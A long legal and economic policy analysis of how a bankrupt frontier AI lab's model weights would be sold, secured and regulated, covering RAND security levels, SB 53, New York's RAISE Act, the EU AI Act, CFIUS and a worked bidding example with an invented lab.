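An estate can lawfully raise money by licensing the same weights several times, but each licensee who receives a copy has to guard it. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 3% chance of leaking the weights each year. The chance of at least one leak within three years is then 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, with one holder, and 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or about 37%, with five. Nobody knows the real figures, and the least careful holder probably adds the most risk. Character.AI's technology will have at least three holders, including Google, if the court approves both sales.

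The seller can require security standards and audits in each licence and ban licensees from passing on the weights. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and let licensees use the model remotely, but an estate that is about to close can't keep running servers. Once the estate has paid its creditors, it also has no reason to enforce the licence terms. Whoever bought the lab's rights would have to enforce them, perhaps against a much larger company with a perpetual licence.

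### Weights that nobody wants

Bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden or worth too little to keep, after creditors have had a chance to object. Ownership then normally returns to the company, which by then may have almost no operations left. A two-year-old model could easily qualify, even if a foreign lab might still use it. Meanwhile, rented machines go back to their owners and a liquidator sells the rest. RAND describes storage devices that companies throw away without wiping as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

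The Bankruptcy Code has no procedure for disposing of model weights like the one it has for medical records. If a bankrupt health-care business can't afford to store its patients' records, section 351 requires the trustee to notify the patients, wait a year and then destroy any unclaimed records so that they can't be recovered.

In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about toxic waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of state laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A state could perhaps use that ruling to stop a trustee from abandoning a dangerous model, but it would first need a law that treats the model as a hazard.

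If no buyer appears, the founders may want to publish the weights so that their work survives. Publication is a leak if an employee posts the file without permission, but not if the board lawfully decides to publish before bankruptcy. Lawful publication still spreads the weights further than most thefts would. Either way, guarding the remaining copies is pointless once the model is public, as RAND notes.

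After filing for bankruptcy, the company would need the court's permission to publish its model weights, which are its main asset. Creditors would object as long as the weights were worth something, but would have no reason to once nobody would pay for them. It is unclear what would have happened to Character.AI's models if nobody had bid for the platform.

### What the court can do

In these cases, a consumer privacy ombudsman works to protect users' data. The US Trustee recommended one for Character.AI (Crowell & Moring, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Before a sale, the ombudsman reviews it and recommends safeguards to the court (Alaska Native News, *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The judge has to consider the ombudsman's report, but the ombudsman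 can't veto the sale (Spencer Fane).

The consumer privacy ombudsman's job is to protect people's personal information. Chafetz and colleagues think one may be needed where a company trained its AI on such information. The ombudsman's review could then cover the weights, but only because of what they might reveal about individuals. The Bankruptcy Code provides for one other kind of ombudsman, who looks after patients when a health-care business goes bankrupt, but it provides for nobody to guard model weights.

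A judge could fill some of the gap by appointing an examiner to investigate how the company protects the weights, or by making a security plan a condition of the sale. The estate could also hire former AI or cybersecurity specialists, whom Chafetz and colleagues recommend for verifying what an AI company owns. Someone would have to request these measures, however, and creditors have little reason to do so.

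The judge can also refuse a bidder, either through the bidding rules or at the final hearing, where the seller has to show a sound business reason for the sale. The seller can choose the best offer even if it isn't the highest, so a buyer with good security could beat a higher bidder without it. But section 363 contains no national security test, and bankruptcy judges mostly ask whether a sale is fair to creditors. A judge would take a federal agency's objection seriously, but the agency has to know about the case to object.

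All of these people could miss a state that hides its role well. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher machine maker that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. The company gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. A judge who had seen only the buyer's paperwork would probably have approved that purchase.

Once a sale closes, opponents have little chance of undoing it on appeal unless a court had put it on hold. Section 363(m) protects a good-faith buyer, even one that knew about the appeal. Courts usually find bad faith only where the buyer committed fraud, colluded with the seller or other bidders, or took grossly unfair advantage of other bidders. A buyer doesn't lose this protection for being foreign or careless about security, but it might for lying to the judge about its owners.

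Opponents of a sale normally have fourteen days after the judge's order to seek a hold, but the seller can ask the judge to waive that delay. The buyer is protected only against appeals, so the president could still use the CFIUS laws to order a foreign buyer to sell what it bought.

### What protection against a state would take

RAND sorts protection for model weights into five security levels, according to the attackers that each should stop.

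| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
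| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts, who broadly agreed about the two lowest security levels (SL1 and SL2) but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

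Two of the SL4 measures conflict with bankruptcy. RAND wants labs to vet their investors, because an investor can use its influence to get access for somebody else, but a company that urgently needs cash will be tempted to take it from anyone. RAND also wants labs to prioritize preventing leaks over their other goals, but a company in Chapter 11 has to get as much as it reasonably can for its creditors. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its court-supervised sale as the best opportunity to "maximize value for all stakeholders". Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that even healthy AI companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a breach. Creditors would suffer even less of that harm.

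RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" in 2024. The task force behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues hopes to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Once labs have made the preparations, which take years, the task force wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Character.AI's planned timetable was shorter than that, at eighty days from petition to closing.

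A bankrupt lab couldn't pay for SL5 security. Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, and thinks nobody is likely to build a highly secure AI data centre without government support. Even SL3 might be too expensive. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, and those labs could still pay their security teams.

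Storing the weights would cost far less than protecting a model in use. The estate could switch the model off, delete the spare copies, keep one or two encrypted copies offline and divide the keys between the company and an independent custodian. That would stop most hackers, though perhaps not a state willing to bribe or threaten the people with the keys. But a lab that switches off its model loses its revenue and customers, so offline storage suits a liquidation but not the sale of the lab as a running business.

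The government could also guard the weights until the sale closed. Nevo proposes small government-backed pilot facilities that could, in an emergency, house models found after training to need strong protection. A good model whose owner can no longer afford to guard it would seem to qualify.

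## Whether safety duties pass to a buyer of model weights

If a buyer acquires a failed lab's shares, little changes legally, because the company that trained the model still exists and keeps its duties. If the buyer acquires only the model weights, California's and New York's laws on frontier models probably don't apply to it, and the European Union's might not either. Many of a lab's safety promises beyond those laws are company policies, which don't bind someone who buys its assets.

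### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), don't mention anyone who acquires a finished model.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

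Suppose a newly formed company buys a bankrupt lab's best model and offers it to the public unchanged. On the plain wording, the company has none of these duties because it hasn't trained a model. The bankrupt lab is still a frontier developer, but it no longer has the model and may soon cease to exist.

The law is less clear if the buyer fine-tunes the model. It counts the computing used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is a frontier model, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a buyer who fine-tunes only lightly, though California could argue that the original training counts towards the buyer's total.

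A rival lab that already trains frontier models, by contrast, has to apply its framework to its own frontier models, which would presumably include one it bought. SB 53 therefore covers the buyers most likely to have a safety team already, but not a shell company or an investment fund with no experience of running a model.

Selling the weights of an unreleased model might count as deploying it under SB 53. The lab would then have to publish a report on the model by the time it handed over the weights, although it could redact trade secrets and security details. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Letting bidders test a model would therefore probably not count.

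### What New York dropped

Under a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the recipient of a frontier model would have taken on the developer's safety duties if the developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes this clause in the version sent to the governor, under which the recipient would become the "large developer".

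Those duties were also stricter than the ones New York eventually adopted. The bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

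The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier article, including its transfer clause. From January 1, 2027, New York will define a frontier developer by whether it trains a frontier model, almost exactly as California does. The act also removes the ban on risky deployment and sets the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

Even the original clause would have passed the duties to a buyer only if the seller kept no rights in the model. A company that received only a non-exclusive licence, as Disney did from Character.AI, would therefore never have taken them on.

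The final law addresses sales only in its disclosure requirement. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more. That would help when a bidder is hiding its backers, but a buyer that hasn't trained any models isn't a large frontier developer and may not have to file.

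New York could try to rely on the penalty provision, which covers "any person" who operates a large frontier model without making a required disclosure. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so a buyer who had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a model could easily afford to keep its owners secret. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so a listed lab would not have to name a Gulf fund that owned 10% of it.

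The RAISE Act also limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A sovereign wealth fund that bought weights directly might argue that it is part of a government and falls outside the law. That argument would be weaker if the fund bought the weights through an ordinary Delaware company.

### When a buyer becomes a provider in Europe

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. In guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) explains that placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot.

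This wording fits an ordinary product launch better than a bankruptcy. If the failed lab already sold access to its model in Europe, the model has already been first made available there, and a buyer who continues the service neither developed nor launched it. The guidelines include no example of a model changing owners and call for a case-by-case assessment. If the lab never released the model in Europe and the buyer does, the Commission would probably treat the buyer as the provider, since otherwise nobody would have the duties.

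One of the guidelines' examples suggests a partial solution. Suppose company A supplies a model to company B outside the EU, and B builds it into a product it sells in the EU. A counts as the model's provider unless it clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case B does. The example concerns suppliers and their customers, but an American estate could put the same exclusion into a sale contract. The buyer would then find it much harder to deny responsibility if it brought the model to the EU.

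A buyer can also become a provider by changing the model in a way that significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold for such a change is more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that means more than 10²⁶ operations, which would also make the buyer a frontier developer in California.

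If the buyer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is thirty times lower in this example. A buyer could therefore become a provider more easily if the bankrupt lab lost its training records.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for someone who modifies a model to become a provider. This matters for safety because removing a model's safeguards can take far less than a third of the computing used to train it, which is the Commission's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly raised the systemic risk, but it would have to depart from that threshold to do so.

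| What the buyer does | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the lab's shares | The lab keeps its duties | The lab keeps its duties |
| Runs purchased weights unchanged | Probably no duties, unless it already trains frontier models | Unclear if the model was already on sale there; probably a provider if the buyer launches it |
| Fine-tunes them lightly | Probably the same | Usually no new duties from the fine-tuning |
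| Retrains them with more than 10²⁶ operations | Becomes a frontier developer | Becomes a provider if that exceeds a third of the original computing |

EU law imposes stricter duties on the companies it does cover. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against theft. The EU's AI Office treats the theft of weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, whereas in California and New York such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order model recalls and to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

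A foreign buyer who runs the weights only at home and offers nothing to customers in Europe or the United States would face little legal risk under any of these laws. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market only when that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### What a bankruptcy court can remove

Before a sale, bankruptcy gives the lab little protection from safety regulators. A state can generally still enforce its safety laws, and it can win an injunction even if obeying would cost the estate money. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* cites *Penn Terra* (1984), in which a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental order against a bankrupt company despite the expense. A state can also establish that the lab owes a fine, but may not be able to collect it from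 the estate.

A bankrupt frontier lab therefore still has to follow its safety framework while it looks for a buyer. But it could stop being a "large" developer in the calendar year after its revenue fell below $500 million, while still holding the same dangerous model.

At the sale, the court can let the buyer take the assets free of claims over what the lab did. In *Trans World Airlines* (2003), the appeals court that covers Delaware let a buyer take an airline's assets free of employment discrimination claims against the old company. The order Disney wants in the Character.AI case would also cover claims by government agencies.

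Such an order doesn't give the buyer immunity for its own later conduct. If Disney builds a dangerous chatbot with the licensed technology, regulators can act against Disney. But they can enforce only the duties that the law already places on a buyer. California could reserve all its powers under SB 53 in a sale order and still have no claim against a buyer that wasn't a frontier developer.

An injunction against the seller doesn't automatically bind a buyer of the software. Kentucky has asked for one that would bind Character.AI's successors, but whether it would bind a particular buyer depends on its terms, the governing law and the buyer's relationship to the company.

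### Company safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. A buyer of shares gets the company with its policy in place. SB 53 gives the policy some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks. But the new owners can change the policy, and if the change is material, they only have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

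The policy doesn't pass to a buyer of assets, because it is neither part of the weights nor a debt attached to them. The same is true of Anthropic's more recent promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A buyer might adopt these commitments voluntarily, but it would be legally safer to promise nothing, because a buyer that advertised the commitments and then ignored them could face a consumer-protection case.

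Labs also make some safety promises in contracts with customers. A buyer that takes over such a contract in bankruptcy normally has to accept its obligations along with its benefits. A hospital or government department that wrote safety terms into its contract might therefore keep them, but only for its own use of the model.

### Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so it has real influence over a sale made before bankruptcy. Directors could start looking for a buyer while the lab still had six months of cash, reject bidders with poor security, or write safety terms into the contract. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

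Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but warns that the company can't assure investors of achieving it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave, but regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

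If founders left during a crisis, the trust could gain power, but creditors would be gaining more at the same time. The board would still choose when to file for Chapter 11 and which offer to recommend, but it would have to justify its choice to a judge. Creditors could object, or ask the court to replace the managers with a trustee. If the estate sold the weights, the trust's special share would stay in the old company. If creditors took over the company, their plan could cancel the share, much as iRobot's plan cancelled its old shareholders' stock.

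The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 after it gave them undertakings. These undertakings allow a Foundation committee to halt the release of a model and require the for-profit company's directors to put the mission first on questions of safety and security.

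The Foundation could probably block a voluntary sale to a careless buyer by replacing any directors who supported it. The attorneys general could go to court if they thought a sale broke the undertakings, and they also supervise what the Foundation does with its shares, which are charitable property.

The states would find the undertakings harder to enforce if the for-profit company went bankrupt. Section 363 requires a bankrupt non-profit to follow the usual state rules when it transfers property, but that wouldn't protect weights owned by a commercial subsidiary. The Foundation would be only a shareholder in that subsidiary, ranking behind its creditors. The states could argue that the undertakings demand safe conduct rather than money, and so survive the bankruptcy for as long as the company keeps operating. New Jersey won a similar argument about hazardous waste in *Torwico* (1993), according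 to the National Law Review. But the undertakings bind OpenAI, and nothing in them clearly binds an outside buyer of the weights. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions for an AI lab.

### Ways to bind the buyer

The most direct remedy is for the judge to approve the sale only if the buyer agrees to act as though it had trained the model. The buyer would have to adopt a safety framework, keep or replace the safeguards, report any theft of the weights and impose the same terms on the next buyer. The sale order should also name an enforcer, such as a state attorney general, because the estate will have closed by the time anything goes wrong. Creditors would probably resist if the terms lowered the price, and someone in court would have to ask the judge to impose them.

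A national security agreement can contain similar terms, and federal agencies can enforce them, but it is available only when CFIUS can review the deal. A sale to an American shell company with careless owners would not require one.

A lab can negotiate contract terms years before a distressed sale, while it still has bargaining power. It could require any lender with security over its weights to agree that, after a default, the weights may be sold only to a buyer who meets a set security standard. The term should apply from the start of the loan, because bankruptcy law might override a term that takes effect only on insolvency. Anthropic is well placed to ask for such terms now. According to thezvi, it has $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so its computing suppliers could be among its largest creditors if it ever failed.

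A promise to an outside safety organisation would be weaker, because the estate could drop the contract and leave the organisation with a claim for damages, which might recover nothing if it had lost no money. Giving an independent custodian some of the decryption keys would offer more practical protection, although a judge could order the custodian to hand them over.

Legislators could also close the gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. New York's abandoned clause would be a reasonable starting point if it also covered buyers who receive a copy of the weights while the seller keeps some rights.

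### Whether a richer buyer is safer

A sale may not make the model more dangerous. A lab that can't pay its staff will struggle to watch for break-ins, test its safeguards or answer regulators. A large technology company can do all three, and if it already trains frontier models, SB 53 probably covers it. Strict conditions on the sale could drive such a buyer away and leave the weights with a lab that will soon have no security engineers. The National Law Review reports that the possible partners Character.AI approached before its bankruptcy liked the product but saw the company's legal and regulatory problems as a serious obstacle.

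This is a strong argument for selling quickly to a capable buyer, but it does little to justify leaving the buyer without duties, because a company that already runs good safeguards would give up very little by promising to keep them. Liability for past conduct was the main reason bidders stayed away from Character.AI, and a court can remove that liability while still holding the buyer to rules about future conduct.

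A wealthy buyer may also end up without the model's safeguards. Many of them are separate from the weights, such as filters that check users' requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A fund could buy the model and find that the filters had gone to another bidder and the staff to a competitor. It could afford to replace both, but might see no reason to if it had bought the model for its own use.

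## How the sale of a frontier lab would run under the rules of December 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to a distressed sale. Anthropic has just had the biggest stock-market listing in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the offering at $81.3 billion, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion with private placements to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The company isn't reliably profitable yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it had returned to an operating loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the loss as $567 million on quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion. A bigger long-run worry is its $895.4 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for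 computing, which equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI is losing much more. It will reportedly burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion; the Financial Times' $13.5 billion figure includes stock-based pay. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, OpenAI has cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. The round was still open on December 2.

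But OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier this year, and it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Its investors are arguing about whether it is worth $1.25 trillion or somewhat less. It can accept a lower valuation long before it has to file for bankruptcy.

The example below therefore uses an invented lab and is not a forecast about either company. The lab loses $300 million a month, about a twelfth of OpenAI's rate.

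### The lab and its bidders

Suppose the lab's best model is at or near the frontier. The lab owes $2 billion to the American cloud company that hosts it, and the debt is secured by most of its assets, including the weights. The lab files for Chapter 11 and follows Character.AI's timetable, with an auction on day 50 and a closing on day 80.

Three buyers bid for the lab. The cloud company offers $5 billion. A Gulf state fund and a Delaware company are both willing to pay more. The Delaware company was registered the week before and won't name its investors.

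| Bidder | Approvals it needs | Earliest likely closing |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Bankruptcy court, merger review | Day 80, or months later if the antitrust authorities investigate |
| Gulf state fund | Bankruptcy court, merger review, CFIUS | About day 154, or day 169 if the case goes to the president |
| Shell company | Bankruptcy court, merger review, and CFIUS if its owners are foreign | Day 80 if its owners are American, otherwise much like the fund |

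The fund's schedule allows two weeks for CFIUS to accept its notice and 90 days for the two stages that a state-owned buyer should expect. The schedule works only if the fund files on the day it wins. If it needs another month to prepare the notice, the lab loses another $300 million.

### The cloud company and the merger authorities

The cloud company can pay $2 billion of its $5 billion bid by cancelling the debt the lab owes it, so it needs only $3 billion in cash, while the other bidders have to raise the full amount of their bids. The other creditors lose nothing from the cancellation, because the first $2 billion of any other buyer's payment would go to the cloud company anyway.

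All three bidders have to make a merger filing. According to the law firm White & Case's guide *Expedited Antitrust Merger Clearances in Bankruptcy* (2020), each bidder files as a possible buyer and the bankrupt company makes a separate filing for each bidder, so the waiting periods can run before the winner is known. Each period lasts 15 days instead of the usual 30. If the authorities formally demand more information (a "second request"), the wait ends 10 days after the buyer has substantially complied, instead of the usual 30, even if the bankrupt company responds slowly.

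The short waiting period applies only to sales under section 363(b). Staff at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed this in 2013, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. If the lab changed hands through a reorganisation plan, as iRobot did, the buyer would have to wait the ordinary 30 days.

A cloud company with no leading model of its own would probably clear this stage quickly, but one that trains frontier models might not, because it would be buying a competitor. According to White & Case, significant merger investigations in 2019 averaged nearly 10 months at the Justice Department and more than 13 at the Federal Trade Commission. A ten-month investigation would cost this lab $3 billion.

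The authorities usually move faster when the target is bankrupt. In 2001 SunGard, which ran back-up computer centres, bid for the same kind of business owned by Comdisco, a bankrupt rival. The Justice Department investigated for two months and then sued, and the trial and appeal took 19 business days in total. SunGard, represented by White & Case, won, although the deal would give it 66% or more of the market under one definition. A similar schedule would delay the cloud company by about three months, slightly longer than the Gulf fund's extra wait.

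The cloud company could also use the failing-firm defence, which allows a merger that would otherwise harm competition if the target is about to leave the market. It would have to show that the lab can't pay its debts, can't reorganise successfully, and has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would threaten competition less. The Gulf fund's bid makes the last point hard to prove, since the fund doesn't train models. A fund like MGX, which holds shares in several competing labs, would look less independent, but it might still worry the merger authorities less than a direct rival would.

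So the merger authorities might prefer the foreign state, while CFIUS would prefer the American company. Two earlier bankruptcy sales don't settle whose preference would prevail, because neither involved a foreign government. SunGard won its case against the government even though Hewlett-Packard, which had no competing business, also wanted to buy Comdisco's. In the other bankruptcy, the court chose CNBC as the buyer of Financial News Network, CNBC's only competitor in cable business news, because a rival bid broke the court's rules. The Federal Trade Commission investigated that sale and then dropped the matter.

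The cloud company and the fund might be tempted to make a private deal in which the fund drops out, lets the cloud company win for $4 billion and takes a share of the lab later. Section 363 in effect forbids this. According to the text on GovInfo, if an agreement among bidders controlled the price, the estate can cancel the sale or recover the shortfall, and the court can add punitive damages if the bidders acted wilfully. An open joint bid, such as the one Johnson Controls and NEC made for A123, at least lets the judge and CFIUS see what each partner would get.

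### What the Gulf fund has to offer

The lab's creditors have to compare $5 billion on day 80 with a larger sum that comes later and may not come at all. If they care only about the average outcome, they should prefer the fund when

p × F + (1 − p) × B − c × t ≥ D

Here p is the chance that CFIUS clears the sale, F is the fund's bid, D is the domestic bid, and B is what the estate could still get from another buyer after a refusal. The lab loses c a month for t extra months.

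The fund would close about 74 days after the cloud company, so t is roughly 2.5. The extra losses come to 0.3 × 2.5, or $0.75 billion, whatever CFIUS decides. Suppose the cloud company would offer only $4 billion after a refusal, because it would know the estate urgently needed to sell. If the creditors put the chance of clearance at 70%, the condition becomes 0.7F + 1.2 − 0.75 ≥ 5, and the fund has to bid at least $6.5 billion, 30% more than the cloud company's original bid. At 95%, it has to bid about $5.8 billion, or 17% more.

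Even a fund that was certain of clearance would have to bid $5.75 billion, because the lab would lose $300 million each month it waited. For a fund with a 70% chance of clearance, each month saved by starting early with CFIUS would lower the necessary bid by about $430 million ($300 million ÷ 0.7). Global Crossing's buyer waited thirteen months for a decision, and this lab would lose $3.9 billion in that time.

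The precedents don't give a reliable value for p. CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase of most of A123 about seven weeks after the court approved it, but it also reportedly made Aramco's venture fund give up a small stake in an AI chip start-up. One creditor could reasonably put p at 50% and another at 90%.

The fund can deal with their doubts by promising to pay a fee if the sale fails. Call the fee R. The estate then gets B + R after a refusal, and the condition becomes

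p × F + (1 − p) × (B + R) − c × t ≥ D

The table gives the lowest bid that the creditors should accept, depending on the fee and on how likely they think clearance is.

| Fee if the sale fails | 50% chance of clearance | 70% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.84 billion |
| $1 billion | $6.5 billion | $6.07 billion | $5.79 billion |
| $1.75 billion | $5.75 billion | $5.75 billion | $5.75 billion |

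A fee of $1.75 billion covers both the drop from $5 billion to $4 billion and the $0.75 billion of extra losses. This leaves the creditors no worse off than if they had accepted the cloud company's offer, so they no longer need to guess what CFIUS will do.

The fee helps a fund that is more confident than the creditors. Suppose the creditors put the chance at 70%, but the fund, which knows its own investors and may have talked to officials, puts it at 95%. The fund then expects to pay about $6.2 billion (0.95 × $6.5 billion) without a fee and about $5.55 billion with the full fee. If it agreed with the creditors on 70%, it would expect to pay $4.55 billion either way and would gain nothing from offering the fee. A fund that refuses to offer one may therefore know of a problem that the creditors don't, though it may also just dislike risk.

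The full fee would be 30% of a $5.75 billion bid, far more than in the earlier cases. Superior Aviation's lost deposit on Hawker Beechcraft was a little under 3% of the price. A 3% fee here would lower the bid the fund needs to make by only about $80 million, assuming a 70% chance of approval. The estate would also want the money in an American account before the review started, because collecting it from a foreign state afterwards could take years.

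The formula probably understates what the fund would have to bid, because it assumes a fixed fallback price even though engineers leave and models age while CFIUS deliberates. If the fallback were $3 billion instead of $4 billion, the fund would have to bid about $6.9 billion at a 70% chance with no fee.

It also assumes that somebody will lend the estate $750 million to survive the wait. That brings the total to about $1.5 billion, including the roughly $800 million the lab loses between its petition and day 80. The cloud company is an obvious lender, but it would rather see the fund run out of time. The fund could lend the money itself, which might also give it a claim to the weights.

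The formula overstates what the fund must bid if the cloud company has antitrust trouble of its own. Suppose the cloud company has a 90% chance of clearance after two extra months, with the same $4 billion fallback. Its $5 billion offer is then worth 4.5 + 0.4 − 0.6, or $4.3 billion. The fund could beat that with a $5.5 billion offer that has a 70% chance of clearance, which is $1 billion less than it needed before.

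### The company that won't name its investors

The shell company might offer $5.2 billion and promise to close on day 80. If its investors are all American, it needs no clearance from CFIUS, and the creditors have good reason to take the extra $200 million.

Creditors may still be tempted to accept a bid from a buyer that a foreign investor controls. HieFo bought its chip business without telling CFIUS and was ordered to give it up twenty months later. By then an estate would normally have paid its creditors and closed. The buyer bears most of the loss from a late order, so creditors who only want their money have little reason to ask who is behind the bid. An estate that knowingly skipped a compulsory filing would be taking a legal risk of its own, but it would have to know who owned the buyer.

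In this example, the current rules perversely reward foreign buyers for hiding. A Gulf fund that declares itself has to offer $6.5 billion at a 70% chance, while a hidden foreign buyer may have to offer only a little more than $5 billion.

A judge could remove most of that advantage by requiring every bidder, before the auction, to disclose its owners, their voting rights and any promised access to technology. A bidder with a good commercial reason for secrecy could give the names confidentially to the court, the US Trustee and CFIUS. The disclosure should also cover investors in a bidder's fund, whose names apparently stayed private in the Character.AI case.

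The shell company would face the same merger-review period as the other buyers. It would also have to find people to run the model. If it has no engineers or computers and can't explain why it wants a frontier model, the judge should probably consider whether it plans to pass the weights to someone who has both.

### What the weights would be worth by closing

A CFIUS case that goes all the way to the president can take 105 days, or fifteen weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that a lead at the frontier lasts a median of about seven weeks. So if the lab had the best model when the review began, the lead could easily have changed hands twice by the end.

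Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, catch up almost as quickly. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The average gap is 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the fund completed the purchase on day 154, about 104 days after the auction, a model that was at the frontier on auction day would be only two or three weeks ahead of the best open-weight model.

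A failing lab probably wouldn't have the best model, since it would have struggled to pay for training. If its model were already two months behind the frontier at the auction, open-weight models would on average have caught up with it six weeks before the fund closed the purchase. The billions of dollars the fund paid would have bought assets that included model weights roughly as good as those available for free.

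*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. Both models come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese buyer in particular would have less reason to bid for an ageing American model.

But averages on a general index can hide the abilities that security officials care about most. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, puts the lag of open models at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. On that figure, a model at the cyber frontier on auction day would still be about two and a half to three and a half months ahead of open models when the fund closed. An attacker can do a lot of damage in three months with a better tool than its targets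 have tested their defences against. Developers may also tune open models to public benchmarks, which would make the real gap wider than the scores suggest.

Age also reduces a model's price faster than its danger. The buyer pays for an advantage over rivals, which disappears once somebody publishes an equally good model. But a model that can find a serious flaw in a water company's software at the auction can still do so when the sale closes. The sale stops adding much danger only when other people can already get a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. In most fields that might take a few months, but it isn't guaranteed for the most dangerous abilities, because developers may not publish the models that have them.

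### What keeps its value longer

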